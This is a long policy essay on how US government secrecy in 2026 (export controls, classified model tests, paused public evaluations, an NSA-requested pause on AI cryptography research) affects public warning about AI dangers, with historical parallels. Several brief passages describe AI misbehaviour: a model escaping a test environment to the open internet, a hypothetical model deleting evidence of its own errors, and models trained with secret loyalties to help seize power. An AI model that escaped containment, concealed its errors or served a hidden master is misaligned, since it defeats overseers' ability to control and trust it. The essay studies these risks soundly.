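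### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize orders needed for national defense. It also lets the president demand information from them. President Joe Biden used that power in an October 2023 executive order to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

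A future president could demand such reports again, and the public might never see them. Officials may not publish information that a company gives them in confidence under the act unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. An official who leaks it can go to prison for up to a year. These rules bind only the government, so the company can still publish its own results. The act can therefore create a warning channel that reaches only officials, which is still better than having none.

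In February 2026, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might declare it essential to national security under the act and compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with calling the company a threat. It is unclear whether the government can use the act to force a company to supply a product on terms it has never offered to anyone. If it can, and the work is classified, a company that already has a facility clearance could be bound by secrecy rules in a contract it did not want.

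### Requests without a law

Officials can also simply ask for secrecy. In June 1977 two Stanford cryptographers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a warning that the keys in the government's new encryption standard were too short. They argued that a machine costing about $20 million could try every possible key in about a day. The NSA, which had helped evaluate the standard, insisted that it was strong enough. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, proved Diffie and Hellman's point by building a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

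The next month an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published much of the work on cryptography. Meyer warned that authors who discussed the subject at international meetings might be breaking the arms export rules. He wrote as a private citizen, and the agency denied having prompted the letter. Stanford's lawyers were worried, so Hellman presented his students' papers at a conference that October to spare the students the legal risk.

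In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers privately concluded that using the export rules to license private cryptographers' ideas was unconstitutional. This left the NSA with little besides persuasion. Its director, Bobby Inman, took the unusual step of arguing publicly that open research could teach foreign governments to protect their messages and so deprive the United States of intelligence. His fear was reasonable, because the NSA's work depends on other countries using weak codes.

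The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group with Inman's support. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, and authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He had seen what the government could do when it had legal power over a paper, and he did not want to help it get used to reviewing papers over which it had none. Some researchers sent in their work, others ignored the scheme, and public cryptography grew rapidly anyway.

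If the scheme had existed in 1977, the NSA could have asked Diffie and Hellman to tone down their warning. They would probably have refused, since they had already been arguing with the agency for two years. A younger researcher who hoped for a government grant might have agreed, and readers would not have known that anything was missing.

The AI companies are easier to persuade than scattered professors because they are few and need the government for many other things. On June 26, 2026, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Four days later, Anthropic promised to show officials its reports on how criminals and foreign governments misuse its models before publishing them. It did not promise to let officials make changes, but an official who sees a report early can ask the company to remove a paragraph,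 as the NSA hoped to do with cryptography papers. In December, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause cryptography research.

Companies have more reason to take these requests seriously after what happened to Fable. According to Sacks, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and sent the letter only when Anthropic refused. Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed ten days before the letter, made early government access to new models voluntary. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

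The First Amendment allows officials to persuade but not to coerce. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may not threaten a business with legal penalties to suppress someone else's speech. To rely on that ruling, a company would need evidence of a threat and would have to sue the government it depends on for contracts and licenses. If it agreed to a polite request over the phone, a judge would have no order to strike down.

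| Instrument | Who is bound | What may be hidden | Can a court review it? | When does it expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified contract | The company and its cleared staff | Whatever the contract's instructions list as secret | Rarely, and judges usually defer | Normally within 25 years, with exemptions |
| Atomic Energy Act | Everyone | Information on nuclear weapons and materials | Yes, if the government prosecutes or seeks a ban | Only when officials release the information |
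| Invention Secrecy Act | The inventor and others who know of the order | An invention in a patent application | Mainly claims for compensation | After a year, unless renewed |
| Export controls | The company and anyone who passes on the technology | Models and unpublished technical knowledge, from foreign nationals | Only on limited grounds, such as the Constitution | No fixed date |
| Defense Production Act | Officials who receive a company's reports | Confidential business information, including test results | Yes, but there are few precedents | No fixed date for the information, though Congress must periodically renew most of the act |
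| Informal request | Nobody, legally | Whatever the company agrees to withhold | Only if officials used threats | When the company stops complying |

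## What has classified review of AI models kept from the public?

In June 2026 President Donald Trump told officials to develop secret tests for the most capable AI models. Officials also reportedly ordered the government's main AI testing center to stop publishing its evaluations, and by December the NSA had persuaded three companies to stop using AI to look for weaknesses in encryption. The public learned of the order and the NSA's effort from reporters. Only the tests are definitely classified, and officials kept the other two steps quiet through internal instructions and private requests.

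### The order of June 2

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of what AI models can do in cyberspace. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to tell the public anything.

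The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a company can ask whether a model it is still developing crosses the NSA's threshold. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose these partners together, and everyone else may wait longer for the model. An earlier draft reportedly allowed the government 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

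Trump added that this part of the order does not authorize a mandatory license for new models. But that clause does not limit officials' powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5.

There are good reasons to keep such tests secret. A company that knew the questions could train its model to fail them and stay below the threshold. A list of the attacks that most worry the NSA would also be useful to attackers. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good. If the NSA tested whether a model could break into a military network but not whether it could shut down a hospital network, a hospital security specialist who was allowed to see the tests might notice the gap at once. The threshold also depends only on cyber abilities, so it might not cover a model that could help someone make a dangerous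 biological virus.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the review might catch problems early but would miss any company that declined to take part. It also warned that storing sensitive details about models on federal computers would create a target for thieves. The administration has not published the framework, which was due by August 1, so outsiders cannot read what participating companies must keep confidential.

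Five weeks before the framework's deadline, OpenAI had already restricted its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Axios reported on December 6 that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). According to the article, the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models".

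VandeHei did not name the models or any sources, and the count may include Fable and GPT-5.6, which the public already knew about. If officials have also stopped other models, the review is less voluntary than the order suggests. The public also misses an important warning, because a rejection presumably means experts found something dangerous. Competitors may be about to build a model with the same abilities, and their testers would want to know what to look for.

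### What the testing center stopped publishing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests new models by agreement with the companies that build them. On June 9 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's order. Gizmodo's summary of the story names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results inside the government.

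The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, who linked the instruction to fears that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials complained that Trump had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman did not explain the pause but said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

CAISI kept publishing some evaluations. It had released evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. The publication list kept by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, also has later entries on two models that another Chinese company, Z.ai, released on June 16 and August 14. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from a third Chinese company, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Either the halt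 was brief or it did not apply to Chinese models.

The list contains no comparable evaluation of a new American model after June, but CAISI had not been publishing many of those before June either. In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published results from joint tests of American models. Since September 2025, all the evaluations of named models on NIST's list have been of Chinese ones. The center's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to their models but, as the Congressional Research Service noted, did not provide for public transparency. So the June instruction may have kept few reports from the public. But it made CAISI less likely to warn the public if it found something alarming in an American model.

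Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote in an August letter that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Under Trump's 2025 AI plan, CAISI was supposed to study this question and publish the results as appropriate. Khanna also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

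Leadership turnover may also explain some of the gaps. CAISI lost one leader in April after four days and another in July after three months, and an agency with that much turnover might publish less even without secrecy. Khanna also mentioned that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and reached the open internet. An outside researcher reported it. Researchers who can run a Chinese model themselves don't need CAISI to warn them about it, but they usually can't test an unreleased American model.

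Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had objected to the halt on June 26. In a letter to Cairncross and another White House official (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he agreed that the NSA should help protect the country from advanced models. But he argued that CAISI's public findings helped other researchers, and that its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models let businesses avoid them. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

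### The pause in cryptography research

Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. Anyone who finds a faster way to solve one may be able to read other people's messages or forge their signatures. On July 28, Anthropic published two such advances, which its researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in operation, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so the company could describe them openly.

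The companies took a very different approach to weaknesses in encryption that people use. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately with the administration since the summer. They told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China might steal the results.

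Anthropic's cryptography research has been on hold since October and Google's nearly stopped in November, Reuters reported on December 6, citing anonymous sources (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, carried by The Jerusalem Post). OpenAI also paused, but Reuters did not give a date. The *New York Times* had reported on December 3 that the NSA asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause. The agency also asked them to leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

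The government gave its own warning on December 2, when the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency told the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It did not name the companies or the weakened methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agency added, in a joint statement with two other offices, that the discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The accompanying guidance did list several methods that operators should find and remove, including some that protect ordinary websites.

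This warning gave people something useful to do without telling attackers how to exploit the weaknesses. According to Axios, it also came sooner than the companies had expected. But many people could not work out what it meant. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published unrelated research on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum methods, and readers confused it with the warning. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts had to explain that they had seen no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption.

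The people best placed to clear up the confusion said little. NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, posted only one statement, late on December 3, and it did not name any methods. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that academic cryptographers had also been largely silent. Soghoian understood that those who knew the details were sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke. That left the NSA as the most useful technical source, although many cryptographers distrust it, with some reason, because it had promoted a suspicious random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG.

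Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave some of the missing details in a joint statement on December 5. They said they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models and had reported them promptly, and that the new post-quantum standards were not affected. They had consulted the government closely about "what to disclose and when", and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They did not mention a pause, and cited an argument by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser against slowing research, although the *Times* reported that both companies had already stopped theirs.

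### How long each step stayed secret

The table gives the lag between each act and the first public account of it. Where only the month is known, the lag is a range.

| Act | When | Who disclosed it | Disclosed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to CAISI to stop publishing | By June 9 | *Wall Street Journal* | June 9 | About a week or less, if it followed Trump's order |
| Companies' talks with the government on encryption | From summer | NSA, in part | December 2 | Roughly 2 to 5 months |
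| OpenAI's pause | Unknown | The Information, a news site | November 30 | Unknown |
| Anthropic's pause | October | *New York Times* | December 3 | 33 to 63 days |
| Google's pause | November | Reuters | December 6 | 6 to 35 days |
| NSA's proposed rules for AI companies | Unknown | Reuters | December 6 | Unknown |
| Rejection of several models | Unknown | Axios, without naming them | December 6 | Unknown |

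These lags are much shorter than the 36 years the Green Run stayed secret. But as with older secrets, the table leaves out anything that nobody has revealed. It also omits the most important lag, because the public still does not know which encryption methods are weak or when the companies found out.

Reporters made nearly all of this public. This may have been easier than reporting on weapons programs, because many of the people who knew worked for private companies. An employee without a clearance who describes a pause in research risks being fired and perhaps sued, but probably not imprisoned.

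### The argument over the pause

In a podcast released on December 6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results. He added that designers of new encryption have to look for attacks on it, and that those attacks may also work on older methods, so a ban on finding weaknesses would also delay repairs. Altman's support is not strong evidence that the policy is wise, since OpenAI needs the government's goodwill for much else.

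Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and allow time for repairs, but she objects to slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust encryption because experts have openly tried and failed to break it. Goldwasser also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers without such a financial interest have long made the same argument.

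The further behind other developers are, the more time the pause provides. In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, quotes the investor Nic Carter's estimate that openly available Chinese models will make the same discoveries six to nine months later. Mowshowitz expects closer to 12. If the American companies found the weaknesses around September, which they have not confirmed, a Chinese model might find them between March and September 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new encryption by mid-2027, several years ahead of schedule, but hospitals and small banks will probably take longer.

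The pause is therefore useful mainly if other organizations upgrade while it lasts. Mowshowitz supports letting the government decide but notes that stopping the research makes it harder to know what will break and to persuade anyone to prepare. A bank's security chief would be more likely to get money for an expensive upgrade if she could tell her board which of the bank's systems were at risk.

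Stealing the models would also defeat the pause. As Mowshowitz points out, a thief could use a company's stolen model to look for the weaknesses even if the company had not. Officials who worry about Chinese spies therefore have to protect the models as well as the mathematics.

### The rules the NSA has proposed

The NSA may want to go further. Reuters reports that it has shown AI companies proposed rules that could require security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptography work. Under the proposal, companies would also limit customers' use of AI to search for weaknesses and give the NSA a first look at any significant findings. Anthropic and OpenAI had already announced on December 5 that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

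Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. In 1978, Justice Department lawyers raised a constitutional objection to licensing private cryptographers' ideas, and a compulsory rule would face the same objection.

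Today, if a researcher at an AI company finds a weakness in the encryption that protects bank transfers, her company can warn the banks privately and publish the details after they fix it. Under the proposed rules, she would have to show the finding to the NSA first. The agency protects American networks but also breaks foreign codes, so it may have a reason to leave the weakness in place for a while. If it classified the finding, for example under a contract with her company, she could go to prison for telling the banks without permission.

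The NSA could answer that in December it promptly warned the public about weaknesses its own codebreakers might have liked to use. This counts in its favor, although at least three companies already knew about the problem and the story had begun to leak. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that by December 7 the technology industry and independent experts were arguing that controls on research would hurt national security.

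## What would a government AI project do to the press and whistleblowers?

The NSA's proposed rules would leave AI companies in private hands. Some people want the government to run the most advanced AI work itself, or at least direct it. Such a project would answer to Congress and inspectors general, as private companies mostly do not. But if it were secret, the customers, competitors and investors who now learn about dangerous models might no longer do so, and its staff could go to prison for describing such a model.

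### The case for a government project

The best-known forecast of a government AI project comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at every kind of mental work. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to follow. He thought private companies could not stop Chinese spies from copying their models and would neglect safety as they raced each other. He also thought no chief executive should command what might become the most powerful weapon in the world.

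Aschenbrenner expected a government AI project to look something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, though he thought it possible that the army would instead put researchers on its payroll. AI companies would more or less "voluntarily" merge their efforts, and a few hundred key researchers would move to a secure site. The researchers would face "extreme vetting", constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave".

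The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, approved the report. They proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the government's top priority rating for orders of AI equipment. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the program would have to use "contract vehicles with AI companies". So despite the comparison to the Manhattan Project, the companies would probably stay private and do the work under contract.

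Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the security company Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists about how a national AI project could work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. It suggested a partnership between the companies and the government, probably under the Energy Department. Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they consulted, including some inside the government, doubted that officials could run such a project well from day to day. The Harrises blacked out parts of the published version and randomized the length of the gaps, so readers cannot tell how much is missing.

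The journalist Spencer Ackerman, who covered the Snowden disclosures for the *Guardian*, wants public ownership for different reasons. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. A follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), argued that the owners should get no compensation and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over. He complained that most people "have no visibility into the labs" and cannot tell whether the companies are building something that could wipe out humanity or committing fraud. Public ownership would not necessarily give people that visibility, because the government would own the test results and officials could classify them.

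### The case against, and control by steps

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes every form of nationalization, from "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns the AI companies, to "soft" forms such as equity stakes. He argues that officials would end up deciding which companies and technical approaches deserve support, when competition is a better way to find out what works. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations. Thierer is mainly concerned with innovation and freedom, but competition also affects early warning, because competitors have a reason to look for each other's mistakes.

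In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) call for a huge but open national AI program. Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, and Matt Chessen is a former diplomat. They argue that a secret military project would concentrate power and make the public suspicious of AI. They would model the program on Apollo, which was public and civilian. Like the Manhattan Project, Apollo cost roughly 0.4 percent of GDP a year.

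Secrecy probably matters more to early warning than who owns a project. Apollo and the Manhattan Project were both government projects, but Apollo was more open. After a fire during a launch rehearsal killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA published its investigation within about three months. At a public hearing, Senator Walter Mondale asked about an earlier internal review that had criticized the spacecraft's builder, and NASA's administrator did not seem to know about the review. This openness let outsiders examine what had gone wrong while the program was still running, though it did not save the astronauts. Much of what Manhattan Project scientists had warned about stayed secret until after the bombs were dropped.

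The government may also gain control gradually, without launching a project. Buying or seizing the companies would be expensive, lead to years of lawsuits and possibly slow the work that officials want to protect. AI is also part of almost every other product at a company like Google. Officials can get much of what they want more cheaply through contracts, export licenses and private requests, and they used all three in 2026. In June, President Donald Trump said the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the big AI companies.

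A small government stake in an AI company would probably not let officials classify the company's own research, because a shareholder does not own the company's documents. Owning half the shares and holding board seats would make it easier to argue that the government "controls" the information, which is enough under the executive order on classification. Voters might not notice the change, because Congress would have to debate a law creating a national AI project, but nobody has to announce when several separate arrangements amount to one.

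### One flaw under three arrangements

Suppose companies plan to use a new AI model to manage their computer systems, and a researcher finds that it sometimes deletes evidence of its own errors. How widely her warning spreads depends a good deal on who she works for.

If an employee finds a flaw in an AI model while doing unclassified research at a private company, her employer may order her to keep quiet. It could fire or sue her if she told a reporter, but she would probably not go to prison. If she said nothing, other people might still find the flaw once the model was on sale. A customer might notice missing records, a university researcher might reproduce the problem, or a competitor might find it. In 2025, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results, and Anthropic found that two OpenAI models were too willing to help with simulated misuse.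 A customer who lost money could also sue, and a judge could order the company to hand over the employee's test results.

If the company instead built the model for the Pentagon under a classified contract, its users would be officials and soldiers who could not lawfully describe the flaw in public. Outside researchers could not test the model, although they might find the same problem in the company's commercial products. Securities rules would keep classified details out of the company's reports to shareholders.

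A lawsuit would also be harder to win. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over defective designs. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications and the contractor warned it of any dangers only the contractor knew about. The company would therefore have a strong legal reason to pass the researcher's warning to the Pentagon, but no comparable reason to tell anyone else.

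A secret government project that sold nothing would have no customers or shareholders. If it had absorbed the leading companies, it would also have no American competitor of similar ability. A researcher who found a flaw could go to an inspector general or a congressional committee cleared to hear her. People harmed by the flaw could sue the government for negligence, but the law exempts decisions that involve policy judgment. In 1987 an appeals court relied on that exemption to overturn awards to people who blamed their cancers on fallout from nuclear bomb tests in Nevada.

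| Channel | Private lab | Private lab on classified work | Secret government project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff speech | Contracts and fear of dismissal limit it | Revealing secrets is a crime; other work as before | Revealing secrets is a crime |
| Outside testing | Anyone can test released models | Cleared testers, except for commercial models | Cleared testers only |
| Rival labs | Can test each other's released models | Can test commercial models | No American rival |
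| User reports | Public | To officials, except for commercial models | To officials, unless the project releases a model |
| Lawsuits | Judges can order a company to produce documents | Contractors' protection and the state secrets privilege | Exemption for policy decisions and the state secrets privilege |
| Shareholder disclosure | Listed companies must report major risks | Same, without classified information | None, except from contractors |
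| Congress | Public hearings and subpoenas | Closed hearings on secret work | Closed hearings, plus control of the budget |
| Freedom of information requests | Only for records that agencies hold | Contracts and agency records, minus secrets | The project's records, minus secrets |

### Would a state project be more accountable?

The first column of the table makes private companies look more open than they often are. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were "trying to crack down" on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. Dozens of people in companies and agencies told the Harrises privately that some labs use their policy teams to filter what officials learn. They also note that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote an internal memo criticizing its security. Another former OpenAI researcher told them the board's function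 was "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed.

Most of this testimony is anonymous. The Harrises were investigating how to run a national project, so they may have heard more from people who were unhappy with the companies. But OpenAI's old agreements with departing employees are consistent with the testimony.

A government project would have overseers that a private lab lacks. An inspector general could demand its records, and Congress could refuse to pay for it. The Harrises would go further than current law. They would require staff to report problems and have overseers talk "directly and constantly" to researchers instead of relying on managers. Aschenbrenner argues that courts, legislatures and the military chain of command have held up for centuries, while the special structures that AI companies invented "collapsed the first time they were tested".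 He was presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman and had to take him back within five days.

Oversight institutions work much less well when they do not know what to ask about. Most members of Congress voted to fund the Manhattan Project without knowing it existed. Aschenbrenner concedes that the country should not repeat this and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders. Inspectors general are less secure than when he wrote, because Trump fired a group of them in January 2025.

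The Harrises want as much transparency as possible, but they also want information about major decisions "closely held". They warn that freedom of information requests and "leaky municipal record-keeping" could reveal a data center's weak points. That may be true, but people near Hanford learned of the Green Run because activists asked for records. A reporter asking a county about a data center's cooling water would be using a channel that the Harrises regard as a security risk.

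Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that if the Western AI companies merged into one project, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise to recognize malpractice and a reason to expose it. Congress could write checks and balances into the project's rules, but the project's leaders might ignore them once they had enough power, whereas a company cannot simply decide to stop having competitors.

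Hadshar and Davidson also give arguments for a single project. It might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, at least among American companies, and its models might be harder to steal. They tentatively conclude that merging is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, and they urge readers who are very confident that merging is net good to be less certain.

Competition is also a weaker check than it might seem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all kept quiet about the weaknesses in encryption until reporters and the NSA had told the public. Competitors have little reason to expose a secret they share, especially when the government has asked them all to keep it. They are more useful for finding flaws in each other's products, which they can test without permission. The government could preserve some of this testing inside a single project by keeping two teams apart, as it did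 with nuclear weapons. The laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore have reviewed each other's designs for decades.

### Where the comparison with the 1940s fails

The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from most of its own workers. A government AI project could not do that with today's AI researchers, because they already know what the companies are trying to build. They have discussed its dangers in public for years, and many of them know reporters.

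Many AI researchers could refuse to join a government project. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball predicted that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would work at a startup instead. By one measure, almost half of the best AI researchers come from China, and many of them might fail a background check or wait years for one. Those the project turned away would still be free to speak. In the 1940s, the American and British governments recruited many of the physicists who could have checked the atomic bomb project's work, but an AI project would leave thousands of qualified critics at universities, small companies and foreign laboratories. They would not know its secrets, but they could say when an official claim was implausible.

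Even inside the project, the strictest rules might cover few people. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research organization RAND, told AI Frontiers that most work in the labs does not require direct access to a leading model's full weights. Only the small groups with that access would need the highest level of protection. The rest could live more normally but would know less about the most dangerous systems.

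A project on this scale could not hide its existence. Everyone the Harrises asked, including people from the intelligence agencies, agreed that its energy use would reveal it to China. Reporters would therefore know which agency to question and could find many of the contractors, which is much more than Harry Truman could find out in 1943. Reporters would have more trouble discovering a technical flaw, because they could know that a data center exists without knowing how the model inside it behaves.

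Another difference from the 1940s is that more than a billion people already use AI. Because there are so many users, they find faults that testers miss. If the government took over only the newest models and left older ones on the market, users would keep finding faults in the older ones, and some of those faults might also exist in the secret models. But users would not see a danger that appeared only in more capable models.

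Foreign models, and open-weight models that anyone can download and run, would give outsiders another way to learn about such dangers. If advanced AI in general could help an amateur make a virus, outside researchers would probably discover this eventually in a Chinese open-weight model. But if the government project were one year ahead, they might find the danger a year after its staff did, and Aschenbrenner thinks even a few months could decide a war. China could also stop releasing its best models.

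Studying foreign models would not reveal a danger specific to the American project. If its managers had trained a model to favor their own instructions over the law, only someone with access to that model or its training records could prove it.

### Fewer human witnesses

The number of people who could provide that proof may fall sharply. In February 2025, staff told Harris and Harris that AI was writing as much as half of the code at their labs, and that they expected the share to reach 75 percent by the end of the year. If AI systems also design and run experiments, a lab might need only a handful of people to supervise work that once took hundreds. One researcher told the Harrises that at some point the only person involved in OpenAI's most secret work "might be literally" its president, Greg Brockman.

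In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine what this could do to democracy. People who wanted to seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse or warn others. AI systems that did the same work and obeyed whoever controlled them could remove that obstacle. Someone could also give a model a secret loyalty by training it to serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. Hadshar and Davidson think such a loyalty would probably be easier to hide in a single project, because fewer independent experts could expose it.

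The same reasoning about coups applies to ordinary hazards that managers would rather ignore. Emilio Segrè discovered the danger at Oak Ridge because he saw workers moving a container of uranium solution and asked them about it. He could still have noticed the danger if machines had been moving the containers, but if machines had replaced him too, someone would have had to assign them to look for it.

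Grimes's formula gives a rough idea of how much a secret's chance of coming out depends on the number of people who know it. With the leak rate he estimated from the FBI laboratory scandal, a secret that 2,000 people know has about an 86 percent chance of coming out within five years. If only 20 people know, the chance is about 2 percent. With his much lower estimate from the NSA's PRISM program, the chances are 4 percent and 0.04 percent. The figures for the smaller group may be too high, since managers would presumably keep the 20 people they trusted most.

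Automated work can leave better evidence than human work. A lab can record every command an AI agent gives and every file it changes, while nobody has a complete record of what the Manhattan Project's staff said to each other. An inspector with those records could learn far more than a whistleblower could remember. But the lab's managers would normally decide what to record, how long to keep it and who could read it. An inspector might also need AI to search so much material, and would have to make sure that the same managers had not trained it.

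Private labs will also lose witnesses. Aschenbrenner warns that a chief executive with superintelligence would not need employees to cooperate in overthrowing the government, because AI would have replaced most of them. A company that sells its most capable model will still have customers who can notice when something is wrong. If it keeps that model for its own research, it will have no more outside witnesses than a secret government project.

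## Can the public be warned without giving the secret away?

A warning about a secret program can help an enemy as well as the people in danger. Most of the officials in this history kept too much secret, but some scientists have withheld their own findings without being ordered to, because they feared how others would use them. Anyone who wants more openness has to say how such findings should be handled.

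### True information that does harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or a general idea that a skilled person could develop without further help, such as the idea of a fission bomb in 1939. Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard", in which someone draws attention to a danger that is already in print. This can help attackers by narrowing their search for the most effective ways to do harm.

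The risk of giving the secret away is a serious objection to public warnings, because a good warning tells people where they are most vulnerable. In the worst cases, disclosure could also do far more harm than secrecy. Secrecy about the Green Run put the people around one plant at risk, while published instructions for making a contagious virus could endanger everyone and could not be taken back.

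Bostrom listed such hazards without trying to weigh them against the benefits of openness. He also noted that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an enemy who notices it may conclude the idea is valuable. One of his examples is the banned memoir *Spycatcher*, which became a bestseller.

### The physicists' ban of 1940

In January 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If the split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might follow. Leo Szilard wanted physicists in the democracies to keep their results from Germany, but Enrico Fermi dismissed the idea when Szilard suggested it to him.

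Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how physicists nearly succeeded in keeping fission research secret in 1939. That March, Szilard's and Fermi's groups in New York found that fission releases neutrons, and they asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr agreed to cooperate despite his doubts. But Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had just published the same discovery and refused to join. The French found it hard to believe that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. A mistaken press release had also led them to think that Americans were already publishing.

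On April 22 Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it, so the paper alerted both countries.

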